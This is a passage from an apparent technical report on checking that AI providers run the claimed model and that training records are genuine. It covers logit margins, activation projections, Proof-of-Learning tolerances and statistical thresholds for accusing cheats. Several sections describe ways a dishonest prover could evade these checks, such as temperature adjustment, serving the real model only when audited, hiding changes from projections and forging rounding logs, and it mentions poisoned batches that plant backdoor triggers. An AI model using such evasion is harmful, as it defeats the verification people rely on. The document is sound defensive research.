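| A | 0.36 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.03 | 2.39 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 1.48 | 2.38 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.21 | 1.31 |

The verifier picks B and the honest prover picks A, with a margin of only 0.04. If the prover had returned C, the margin would be 1.10, far more than these rounding differences could cause. Without the seed, C would look like an honest sample, because the model gives it a 9% chance.

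The rate of disagreement also reveals something about the hidden logits. Fanucci and El Hassani use the result that, with Gumbel-max sampling and shared noise,

TV ≤ P(tokens differ) ≤ 2TV/(1 + TV).

In one honest test, the average total variation distance was 0.0122. By the bounds, between 1.2% and 2.4% of tokens should differ, and the measured share was 1.55%. So a verifier that sees only tokens can estimate the average total variation distance to within a factor of two.

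The specification should fix the sampling method, because the same logit noise can change more tokens under some methods than others. Inverse sampling lines up the tokens' probabilities in vocabulary order and picks the token where a single random number falls. Small changes to the probabilities of many unlikely tokens can therefore move the boundaries of a likely one. In the same honest test, using inverse sampling raised the disagreement from 1.55% to 3.73%.

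### Clipping and averaging the margins

One token is rarely enough to distinguish honest noise from tampering, so the verifier averages the margins over a batch. It first clips each margin to a maximum, Δmax. Sampling programs often discard all but the most likely tokens, and without this maximum, the margin would be infinite if the verifier's program discarded the prover's token.

Suppose 98 of 100 tokens match, each with a margin of zero, and the other two have margins of 0.04 and 1.10. The average margin is 0.0114. Capping each margin at 0.5 lowers the average to 0.0054 and reduces the larger margin's share of the total from 96% to 93%.

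Karvonen and colleagues based the maximum on the honest scores. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile worked well for finding compression, which adds many modest margins, but clipping near the 99.999th percentile was better for finding rare faults. A good choice of maximum could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

In one simulated bug, the program picked 1% of tokens by choosing at random between the two candidates with the highest logits. The ordinary average did not detect this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but an average of only the largest 0.01% of margins did, using 10,000 tokens.

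Clipping limits the effect of any one token, including one that a prover changes on purpose. To catch a single altered token, a verifier should therefore test the largest margin separately. Fanucci and El Hassani reject a reply if any margin exceeds 8, regardless of the average margin.

Cross-entropy, the average of -ln *p* for the prover's tokens, is a simpler score that needs no seed, but a prover can evade it by adjusting the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues took a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokens had slightly too high a cross-entropy, and lowered its temperature from 1.0 to 0.89. Detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while the average Token-DiFR margin rose from 0.04 to 0.05.

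At temperature zero there is no sampling noise to synchronise, so a customer can audit any provider of a public model without the provider's help. But a dishonest provider could evade this audit by running the proper model only for temperature-zero requests. Auditing requests at other temperatures requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method, but a verifier can then check any logged request, as Karvonen and colleagues note.

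### Random projections of activations

Sampled tokens are a coarse signal because a matching token has a margin of zero however much the logits moved. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B still picked 93% of the expected tokens. Activation-DiFR instead uses the activations, which change at every position.

Sending all of them would be expensive, so the prover multiplies its list of *D* activations, *a*, by a random matrix *P* with *k* rows and *D* columns. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The verifier does the same with its own activations, *â*, and computes

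*d* = ‖*Pa* - *Pâ*‖.

On average, *d*² is *k*/*D* times the full squared distance. With 4,096 activations and 32 rows, the prover sends 32 numbers and the squared distance shrinks by a factor of about 128. The result varies with the random matrix, typically by about 25% for 32 rows. This variation matters little if the distances from honest and dishonest runs are far apart.

A prover serving a compressed model would also have to run the proper model to fake the right numbers, so it would save no compute. This would deter a prover that wants to save compute, but not one willing to use more of it to tamper. If that prover knows *P* beforehand, it could try to confine its changes to the thousands of directions that *P* discards. Revealing *P* only after the prover commits to its activations would prevent this, but the prover would have to store the activations until then.

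The projections don't check the sampling. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, they were close to chance at detecting a wrong seed or a changed temperature when false accusations were kept below 1%.

### Results with honest set-ups pooled

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine configurations each. The reference was vLLM on one H200 in BF16 at temperature 1.0. The other four honest configurations were Transformers on one H200 and the three remaining vLLM set-ups from the calibration set described earlier. The four dishonest configurations used 4-bit weights, an FP8 cache (the stored attention data), a temperature of 1.1 and a wrong seed, respectively.

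The table gives two measures for Token-DiFR on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The first is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second is a stricter version of AUC that counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict | FP8 cache, AUC | FP8 cache, strict |
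|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The headline result, that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights, uses the ordinary AUC. A verifier that wants few false accusations would need closer to 1,000 tokens. For Activation-DiFR, the headline result is detection with two tokens, where the ordinary AUC is 0.9997 and the strict AUC is 0.985. With four tokens, both round to 1. Detecting an FP8 cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 output tokens in the two smaller models, and activations from about 16 tokens in the largest.

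Pooling the honest configurations made almost no difference for the smaller models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, pooling hid the change in temperature, and the strict AUC for that change was still only 0.4975 at 10,000 tokens.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B run, checked on one H200 | Matching tokens | Mean margin | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, vLLM, one H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
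| Honest, vLLM, four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Honest, vLLM, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| Honest, Transformers, one H200 | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| FP8 cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 | 3.07 |

All the dishonest runs used the same chip as the verifier. The higher temperature changed so few tokens that those runs resemble the verifier's own more closely than honest A100 runs do, so any threshold that accepts the A100 runs must also accept the higher-temperature ones. The activation check also needs more data when the hardware is mixed. Detecting the FP8 cache at a strict AUC of 0.999 required the prover to send 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, and 7.25 when the prover used A100s.

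Pooling creates the same trade-off for text-only audits. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), calibrating on a single reference can raise more false alarms, while calibrating on a broad pool can make a test less sensitive. Its test, which counts replies that stay improbable for the claimed model at several temperatures, had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a provider swapped the model for 10% of requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

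Fanucci and El Hassani ran a shared-seed check on a live network, using replies from 161 accounts that generated training data on their own machines. Match rates on maths problems clustered near 0.993, 0.986 and 0.967, nearly the same values that an FP32 last layer, a BF16 last layer and FP8 weights had given in the laboratory. A fourth cluster near 0.955, from RTX 5090 cards, is still unexplained. The network accepts any match rate above 0.90, a threshold that excludes 4-bit weights (about 0.855) and was deliberately set to allow FP8.

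On their 9-billion-parameter model, a check of single replies could barely distinguish an FP8 cache from honest BF16, with an AUC of 0.55. This doesn't contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who tested other models, pooled thousands of tokens and measured the size of each margin instead of counting matches.

### Leaving Transformers out of the honest pool

Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers runs out of their main results for Qwen3-30B-A3B because the margins were as large as those an FP8 cache produces, which they considered too large to accept as noise. When those runs were included, the test had trouble detecting an FP8 cache, although it still detected 4-bit weights.

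They assume that a discrepancy as large as a known fault should count as a fault, whatever caused it. A customer who wants only vLLM's behaviour might agree, but an honest provider that ran Transformers would fail such a test. The 1% limit on false accusations doesn't cover this failure, because it applies only to the configurations left in the pool. The provider has done something wrong if the specification forbade Transformers in advance, but not if the verifier decided to exclude it after seeing the scores.

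The rule was also applied inconsistently. The single A100 stayed in the pool, although its 99th percentile was higher than the FP8 cache's (0.61 against 0.52) and its 99.9th percentile was more than twice as high. By the stated standard, it should probably have been excluded too.

Transformers isn't noisy in general, since its margins on the two dense models were about the same as vLLM's. The sampling code can't be the cause either, because Karvonen and colleagues made Transformers copy vLLM's sampling procedure. They couldn't tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or some detail of the software was responsible. The choice of experts is a likely candidate, because Yu and colleagues found the same contrast between dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same two engines.

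Other differences in specification can look like fraud. Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services running Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. Groq's scores were close to the BF16 reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the FP8 version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explains much of the gap. A verifier should rule out such causes before treating a large margin as evidence of a cheaper model.

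### An FP32 baseline in AWS's tests

Every margin in these experiments measures distance from vLLM on an H200, which has its own rounding errors, so we can't tell from a large margin which of the two runs is less accurate. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, faces this problem when it tests vLLM on its own Trainium chips.

AWS's *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design*, updated in July 2026, describes two tests that both use teacher forcing. The simpler one compares the chip's logits with a reference and allows a larger relative error for lower-ranked tokens.

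| Logits compared | Largest relative error allowed |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 1.1% |
| Top 50 | 2% |
| Top 1,000 | 3% |
| All | 5% |

This puts the tightest limit where an error is most likely to change the chosen token. The limits suit debugging better than fraud detection. For a logit of 20, a 1.1% error is 0.22, or nearly two BF16 steps. If one token's logit rises by that much and another's falls equally, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of about 1.55.

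The second test adds two runs on an ordinary processor, one in FP32 as a baseline and one in BF16. The difference between them is the error that BF16 itself causes. AWS compares this error with the difference between the FP32 run and the chip's BF16 run. If the two are about the same size, the number format explains the chip's errors. If the chip's errors are much larger, its software probably has a bug.

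The chip passes if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its logits are within the fixed limits for every prompt.
- The standard deviation of its errors is no larger than that of the ordinary BF16 run.
- The Bhattacharyya coefficient of the two error distributions is at least 0.99.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two distributions overlap. For histograms with shares *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, it is Σ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), which equals 1 when the histograms are identical. If both sets of errors are normal with mean zero, a minimum of 0.99 allows one standard deviation to be up to about 22% larger than the other.

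The position of a failure helps locate the bug. AWS's *Accuracy Debugging Design* attributes excess error at the first new token to prefill, giving the example of a worst error 7.25 times that of ordinary BF16. If the first token passes and later ones fail, the fault is more likely in decode or the stored attention data. Errors between 1 and 2 times those of ordinary BF16 are borderline and may depend on the prompt.

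Accepting a run that meets any one of the three conditions makes sense for engineers who want to avoid false alarms, but it gives a cheating prover three ways to pass. A prover that computed in FP32 would have almost no rounding error, so it could make deliberate changes as large as ordinary BF16 noise and still meet the second condition. A verifier should calibrate its tests together and require a run to pass all of them.

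The FP32 baseline could also help decide whether to exclude Transformers. If Transformers' runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B were as close to FP32 as vLLM's, excluding them would penalise a provider for differing from the reference, not for computing less accurately. The FP32 model would have to replay each engine's expert choices and check them separately. Otherwise, a few near-ties between experts in the router could dominate the comparison.

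## Tolerances for weights after each training step

The checks described so far compare runs of a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights at every step and carries rounding differences forward, so after many steps an honest re-run can produce weights that look like a different model's. The right tolerance therefore depends on how many steps the verifier repeats and which ones.

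### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme that later work on checking training has built on or criticised. The scheme was meant to let a company prove that it trained a model that someone else claims to own, and to let a developer that splits a training job among strangers' computers check their work.

The prover saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of that data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Call one checkpoint *A* and the next one *B*. The verifier loads *A*, repeats the *k* steps with the same batches and gets its own version, *B*′. It accepts the segment if

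‖*B*′ - *B*‖ ≤ *τ*.

To save work, the verifier checks only a few updates in each epoch (one pass through the training data). It picks the largest ones because Jia and colleagues expected forged records to contain unusually large updates.

The tolerance *τ* has to be larger than the largest honest reproduction error. Jia and colleagues use a reference distance as the upper limit, the distance between two models with the same design and training data but different initial weights and batch orders. They treat two models that far apart as unrelated.

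They tested this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Training took 200 epochs of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps. The reference distance was about 71.4 in the L2 norm. The table gives the largest honest error as a fraction of the reference distance.

| Measure | One step | Whole run | Whole run, deterministic operations |
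|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| L2 norm | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| Maximum norm | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Cosine distance | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |

The verifier can set the tolerance for a single step anywhere within a thousandfold range, but has almost no such range over the whole run. A re-run with the same initial weights and batches ended nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

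For the runs in the last column, PyTorch used only operations it lists as deterministic. These operations slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They also didn't reduce the error for ResNet-50, a larger classifier, probably because PyTorch's settings don't control its main source of variation.

### Steps between checkpoints

A longer interval between checkpoints reduces storage. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, or roughly 1 MB in FP32, so saving every step would take about 84 GB, while saving once per epoch would take about 0.2 GB. Jia and colleagues found that checkpoints one epoch apart still gave errors well below the reference distance, and below the 0.569 from the deterministic whole run. Many developers already save checkpoints once per epoch.

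They also varied the learning rate with 12 steps between checkpoints. The error changed little at rates well below 1 but rose sharply at 1, perhaps because training became unstable.

The reference distance is a weak upper limit on the tolerance, though. A tolerance just below it would catch a prover that handed in an unrelated model, but not one that altered the data in one batch, which would move the weights by only a tiny fraction of 71.4. The tolerance should depend on the smallest change the verifier wants to catch. Jia and colleagues also suggest setting it to the average size of a few updates, which is much tighter. But if the verifier repeats only one step, that tolerance is about as large as the step's whole update.

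### Noise that changes from step to step

In their theory, Jia and colleagues write each training step as

new weights = old weights - *η* × gradient + *z*,

where *η* is the learning rate and *z* is noise from the hardware and software. They assume that *z* is independent and identically distributed. In other words, the noise has the same distribution at every step, and the noise at one step says nothing about the noise at another. On that assumption, one tolerance can serve every step. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, who include several of the same researchers, call the assumption oversimplified.

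Even if it held, the total error would not simply be the sum of the errors from each step. If independent errors with mean zero only added up, their total would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Over 78,000 steps, the error would grow by a factor of 279, from 0.001 to about 0.28, not 0.955. The error is probably larger because the two runs compute different gradients once their weights differ, so later steps magnify the difference.

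Measurements on a language model show faster growth. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes three training runs of a one-billion-parameter model with the same seed, code and settings. After one step, the weights differed by 2.5 millionths of their size. After 100 steps, they differed by about 2%, nearly 8,000 times as much. Independent errors of constant size would have grown tenfold. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which could explain part of the faster growth. Putting the runs on different machines with the same GPU model had almost no effect.

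A separate re-run continued to the end of training. Its final weights had a cosine similarity of 0.110 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two models with different seeds scored 0.0004. As with ResNet-20, the verifier would learn very little from comparing only the final weights.

The noise in a single step changes during training too. With plain gradient descent, the error in the new weights is roughly the learning rate *η* times the rounding error in the gradient. Suppose the rounding error is always 1/100,000 of the gradient's length. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of length 10, the error in the weights is 0.00001. Later, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of length 1, it is 0.00000001. A tolerance that fits the early step is 1,000 times too loose for the later one.

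The relative error may grow as the gradient shrinks. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. If those gradients increasingly cancel as the model improves, the average shrinks faster than its rounding error, for the same reason that small sums of large terms are inaccurate.

It is also doubtful that rounding errors at different steps are independent. A chip that rounds differently from the verifier's chip does so in the same way whenever the inputs are the same, and neighbouring steps use nearly the same weights.

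The verifier should also calibrate its tolerance on the kind of steps it will check. If it checks only the largest updates, as Jia and colleagues propose, it will probably see larger honest errors than on randomly chosen steps.

### Adam's first step

Many developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes), or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares. It changes the weight by

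-*η* *m*/(√*v* + *ε*),

after correcting both averages for having started at zero. The constant *ε* prevents division by zero and is often 10^-8. On the first step, the corrected *m* is just the gradient *g* and the corrected *v* is *g*², so the change is

-*η* *g*/(|*g*| + *ε*).

Suppose one run computes a gradient of +10^-6 for a weight and an honest re-run computes -10^-6. The first run moves the weight by -0.99*η* and the second by +0.99*η*. The gradients differ by 0.000002, but the weights end up 1.98*η* apart, almost the largest gap possible. With plain gradient descent, the gap would be 0.000002*η*, about a million times smaller.

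Rounding can flip a gradient's sign when the contributions from different examples nearly cancel. When the gradient is large, rounding has little effect on Adam's first step. For example, if *g* changes from 1 to 1.000002, the step changes by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴*η*.

This affects the choice of distance measure. If one weight in a million moves the wrong way and the rest agree, the L2 distance between the two runs is about 0.2% of the size of the update. The maximum norm of the difference is 1.98*η*, the same as if every weight had moved the wrong way, so it is nearly useless here.

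Later in training, the effect of a flip depends on the optimizer's state. With Adam's usual settings, each new gradient makes up 10% of *m*. If a weight's gradients are typically about 10^-6 in size, the same flip changes that step's result by about 0.2*η* instead of 1.98*η*. The difference stays in *m* and shrinks by 10% per step, so the weights still drift apart by about 2*η* in total over the following steps. A verifier that repeats one step measures only a tenth of this total. If the gradients are typically about 10^-3 in size, the flip changes the step's result by only 0.0002*η*.

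The verifier therefore needs the saved values of *m* and *v* as well as the weights. If it started both averages at zero in the middle of a run, its first step would be as sensitive as the one above, and it would compute a different update from the prover's. Saving *m* and *v* triples the size of a checkpoint if they use the same number format as the weights.

### The smallest and largest usable tolerance

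Fang and colleagues consider what the best tolerance for a single step would be if the verifier could repeat the step many times from the same checkpoint on honest machines and measure how far each result lies from the average. They prove that any required acceptance rate, such as 99%, has a smallest tolerance that achieves it.

The proof assumes that honest results vary continuously. If they fall into clusters, as results from different chips do, the acceptance rate jumps as the tolerance increases, and there may be no tolerance that accepts exactly 99% of honest results. The verifier can then use the smallest tolerance that accepts at least 99%.

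Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for fraud. If dishonest results follow a known distribution, there is a largest tolerance that keeps the rate of missed fraud below a chosen level.

Suppose that honest distances at some step are spread evenly from 0 to 10 millionths, and dishonest ones from 20 to 120 millionths. The tolerance must be at least 9.9 millionths to accept 99% of honest runs, and at most 21 millionths to miss no more than 1% of fraud. Any value from 9.9 to 21 millionths meets both requirements.

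If the prover makes subtler changes, with distances from 5 to 105, the largest tolerance that still catches enough fraud falls to 6, below the 9.9 that honest runs need. At 6, the verifier rejects 40% of honest runs, and at 9.9 it misses 4.9% of fraud. No tolerance meets both requirements unless the verifier first reduces the overlap between honest and fraudulent distances.

The upper limit is much harder to find than the lower one because the verifier can estimate honest distances by running honest machines, but the prover controls the dishonest ones. Fang and colleagues therefore focus on the smallest tolerance that accepts enough honest runs. This tolerance also meets the fraud requirement whenever any tolerance can meet both requirements.

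They prove only that this tolerance exists, and how to construct it remains an open problem. Measuring it directly would take many re-runs of every step the verifier checks. The theorem also applies to distances from the average honest result, but a verifier usually has only a single re-run, which has its own errors. If the two parties' errors are independent and equally large, the typical distance between their results is √2 times the typical distance from the average.

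The verifier could use less compute by repeating each sampled segment on two or three permitted configurations and basing that segment's tolerance on how far the results differ. This tolerance would adapt to the learning rate, gradients and optimizer state without a theory of how each affects the noise. But a few re-runs can't show how rare a large honest error is, so the verifier would still need a safety margin from a wider calibration.

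### Scaling the tolerance to the update

Researchers have exploited loose fixed tolerances to get false training records accepted. Fang and colleagues suggest scaling the tolerance to the size of the update instead. Let *g* = *B* - *A* be the prover's update and *g*′ = *B*′ - *A* the verifier's. The tolerance is then

*τ* = *α* × min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖).

They reason that training still works despite honest noise, so the noise shouldn't change the direction of an update much. This rule limits the distance between the two updates and therefore also the angle between them, which can't exceed 2 arcsin(*α*/2). That is 5.7° for *α* = 0.1 and 60° for *α* = 1.

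With *α* = 1, the rule rejected all the forged records that Fang and colleagues tried. This tolerance is still very loose, because it would accept an update that is in the right direction but almost twice the correct size.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a similar rule and sets the limit from measurements. It divides ‖*B*′ - *B*‖ by ‖*B*′ - *A*‖, the distance the weights moved in the verifier's re-run. The verifier first trains a reference model and re-runs segments of that training. The tolerance is ten times the largest error found in these re-runs, with a minimum of 0.0001.

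They tested it on three kinds of small network with at most about 500,000 weights, all trained with Adam. The verifier re-ran ten 50-step segments from each submitted run. Every run with flipped gradient signs or corrupted training data failed verification, even when the prover altered only 10% of the gradient entries or training examples.

The tolerance varied much more for one of the networks, an image classifier, because its GPU kernels didn't give repeatable results. It ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across model sizes and reference runs, so the largest honest errors ranged from about 0.5% to 8.4% of the distance moved. A prover that skips a segment and resubmits the starting weights has an error of exactly 1, which fails even at 0.84. But in one segment, a prover that had done only the first 35 of the 50 steps passed, with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65.

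About 3% of honest runs of the image classifier failed the re-run test. Nguyen and colleagues then trained new reference models in two further experiments at one model size, and the false accusations disappeared. A tolerance based on one reference run evidently depends a good deal on that run, so the researchers suggest calibrating on several runs.

Scaling also works less well when updates are very small, because weights have limited precision. Near 0.1, FP32 numbers are about 0.000000007 apart. If a weight there moves by 0.0000001 in a training step, the smallest possible nonzero difference between two results is already 7% of that movement. The verifier can add a small constant to the tolerance, as in the mixed test for activations, but it should base the constant on the number format and keep it well below the size of a normal update.

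### Logging the rounding decisions

Another option is to remove the honest numerical differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have both parties compute each layer in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) and round its output to FP32. This removes most differences between chips, but two results on opposite sides of a rounding midpoint still round to different values.

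To handle values near a rounding boundary, the prover logs which way it rounded and the verifier copies it. For example, if values are measured in FP32 steps, the available numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the prover computes 0.5001 and the verifier 0.4999, they round to 1 and 0. The prover logged "up", so the verifier changes its 0 to 1.

The prover logs a rounding direction only if its value is further than some threshold from the nearest FP32 number, and otherwise writes "ignore". Without the threshold, following the log could create a mismatch. For example, if values are rounded to whole numbers, the prover's 0.9999 and the verifier's 1.0001 both round to 1, but a logged direction of "up" would make the verifier round to 2.

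Srivastava and colleagues set this threshold separately for each type of layer. They run the layer on two GPU types with the same random inputs and collect the cases in which the outputs round differently. For each case, they record how far both values were from the FP32 numbers they rounded to. They then use a binary search to find the largest threshold that does not exceed any of these distances. The last column of the table assumes that values are spread evenly between FP32 numbers.

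| Layer | Threshold, in FP32 steps | Outputs that need a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.305 | 39% |
| Linear | 0.465 | 7% |
| Batch normalisation | 0.499 | 0.2% |
| Layer normalisation | 0.499 | 0.2% |

Convolutions, which contain many sums of products, differ most between chips. Normalisation differs least here because both parties start each layer from identical inputs.

The method gave identical weights on three NVIDIA GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), both for a full training run of ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare, while rounding without the log did not. Because the method gives identical weights, the verifier can compare hashes of checkpoints and needs no tolerance for the weights.

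As with stochastic rounding, sharing a seed wasn't enough to give both parties the same random numbers. PyTorch gave different results on some GPUs for requests of more than 40,960 numbers. Srivastava and colleagues solved this by requesting the numbers in smaller batches.

The table shows what the method costs for each training step.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log, one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
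| Log, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the prover | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the verifier | 31 s | 13.5 s |

Almost all of the log is unnecessary. The verifier needed to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, out of tens or hundreds of millions, but the prover can't tell in advance which ones.

Srivastava and colleagues say that saving GPT-2's weights at every step would take over 140 times as much storage as the log. That comparison favours their method, since Proof-of-Learning doesn't require a checkpoint at every step. With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the prover would store 2.78 GB of checkpoints, compared with about 20 GB of logs.

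For large language models, FP64 is probably a bigger obstacle, since AI chips do BF16 arithmetic many times faster. The same idea could apply to kernels that add in FP32 and store in BF16, but these experiments don't test that combination. It would be less suitable for FP8 on chips that keep only 13 binary places, because totals from honest runs can differ too much there.

A dishonest prover could also choose which way to round values that lie close enough to a midpoint. If a run has *n* such values, the prover can pick its preferred model from up to 2^*n* possibilities. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't produce an arbitrary backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), because every candidate still comes from the agreed data and settings. In their measurements, changing the GPU moved the weights by 1.1 on average, compared with 133 for changing the data order.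 They leave a full analysis to future work.

Their correction rule follows the log whenever the logged direction disagrees with the verifier's, without checking that the verifier's value is near a midpoint. A prover could therefore use false entries to shift many values by one FP32 step. The verifier can prevent this by rejecting any correction to a value that lies further from a midpoint than the chips' known differences allow.

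### Tests on language models

A re-run needs no tolerance if the software and hardware reproduce results exactly. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) reports two complete language-model training runs of 2,048 steps that the researchers repeated from the initial seed. All the losses, final weights and Adam averages matched bit for bit, even though one repeat used a different RTX 4090. Each model was small enough to fit on one consumer GPU. The one-billion-parameter runs with the same seed differed after a single step, so a verifier can't assume that matching settings will give matching weights.

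In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) test a tolerance on single steps of fine-tuning. The verifier starts from the prover's previous checkpoint and repeats one step, updating only the final layer, which produces the logits, and up to five layers before it. The verifier then measures the L2 distance between those weights and the prover's. The threshold is a high percentile of the distances between the verifier's own honest runs.

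The verifier can freeze the earlier layers without affecting the last layers' gradients in the first step, because both parties compute them from the same starting weights. By the second step, only the prover's earlier layers have changed, so the method became less sensitive when Seddik and colleagues repeated two to four steps.

The experiments used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on one H100. The dishonest prover poisoned the batch with examples that taught the model to refuse harmless requests or obey harmful ones when a trigger appeared. For three of the models, the distance rose clearly above the honest level when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rise appeared only at about 50% if the verifier checked just the final layer, and at a lower percentage if it checked more layers. The check took as little as a third as long as a normal training step.

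Seddik and colleagues report these results as ratios of distances, not as rates of false accusation and missed fraud. They assume both parties have identical hardware, so the threshold doesn't cover differences between chips. They also say the method still needs testing on larger models and on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

The training loss (the model's average error) is easier to compare than the weights. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compares fine-tuning runs on two sets of software by their loss on unseen text, measured at 42 points. It warns that two different models can have the same average loss, so a match is weak evidence against tampering. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a more thorough check of GPT-2 against a reference program, which compares the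 activations, the loss, all 148 gradient tensors and the result of ten AdamW steps. These are all compared because a program can compute the correct loss and still have a fault in its gradients or optimizer.

The largest model in these studies has 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the studies gives error rates for a re-run tolerance in pre-training spread over thousands of chips. Such training adds up gradients from many machines, and a verifier with fewer machines may have to add them in a different order. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. A verifier of a frontier training run would therefore have to measure the discrepancies between honest runs on the same system, at several stages of training, before it could justify a tolerance.

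## When a discrepancy justifies an accusation

A cheating prover can produce a result outside the tolerance, but so can an unusually noisy honest run, a software bug or a faulty chip. An accusation can drive away a company's customers or break up an agreement between states, so the verifier should work out how likely each explanation is before it acts.

### The null hypothesis covers every permitted machine

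Statisticians would treat the decision whether to accuse the prover as a hypothesis test. For Karvonen and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the prover followed the specification and any discrepancy comes from acceptable numerical noise. The verifier rejects this hypothesis only on strong evidence. The alternative is that the prover departed from the specification, for example by using different weights.

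An honest prover may use any permitted configuration, so the test's false accusation rate is the highest rate for any of them:

*α* = max over *c* of P(*S* > *τ* | *c*).

A pooled average can hide this highest rate, as it did in the earlier example with 96 A100 runs and 4 H100 runs.

Pooling can also make a test seem better at finding fraud than it is. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the honest pool mixed several set-ups, while every dishonest run came from a single H200. Their classifiers could use the hardware difference to separate the two groups, and sometimes scored slightly above chance on runs that should have been indistinguishable. The effect was small, but comparing honest and dishonest runs on the same chip would avoid it.

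### Likelihood ratios and costs

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed discrepancy if the prover cheated, divided by its probability if the prover was honest. In this invented example, the verifier sorts discrepancies into three sizes.

| Discrepancy | Share of honest runs | Share of dishonest runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Medium | 9% | 40% | 4.4 |
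| High | 1% | 40% | 40 |

A verifier that rejects only high discrepancies catches 40% of dishonest runs and falsely accuses 1% of honest ones. If it rejects medium ones too, it catches 80% but falsely accuses 10%. Plotting these pairs of rates for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC figures in the section on logits are areas under such curves. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test catches more fraud at a given false accusation rate than one that applies a threshold to the likelihood ratio.

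The lemma assumes one honest and one dishonest distribution. If the specification permits several configurations, the verifier can divide by the probability under whichever fits the observation best. The test remains valid, as Brannath and Fischer (2026) note in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*. As with training steps, the dishonest distribution is harder to define than the honest one. The verifier can calculate a ratio for each specific suspicion, such as 4-bit weights, but may miss a kind of fraud it didn't think of.

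To keep its average cost as low as possible, the verifier should accuse when

likelihood ratio > (*C*_A/*C*_M) × (1 - *π*)/*π*,

where *C*_A is the cost of a false accusation, *C*_M is the cost of a missed fraud and *π* is the share of runs that are dishonest. If one run in ten is dishonest and a false accusation costs five times as much as a missed fraud, the threshold is 5 × 9 = 45. Even a high discrepancy in the table would not justify an accusation. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 9 and a high discrepancy would be enough.

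### When few provers cheat

Suppose 0.1% of provers cheat, and a test accuses 99% of cheats and 1% of honest provers. Among 100,000 provers, the test accuses 99 of the 100 cheats and 999 of the 99,900 honest provers. Only 99 of the 1,098 accusations, about 9%, are correct.

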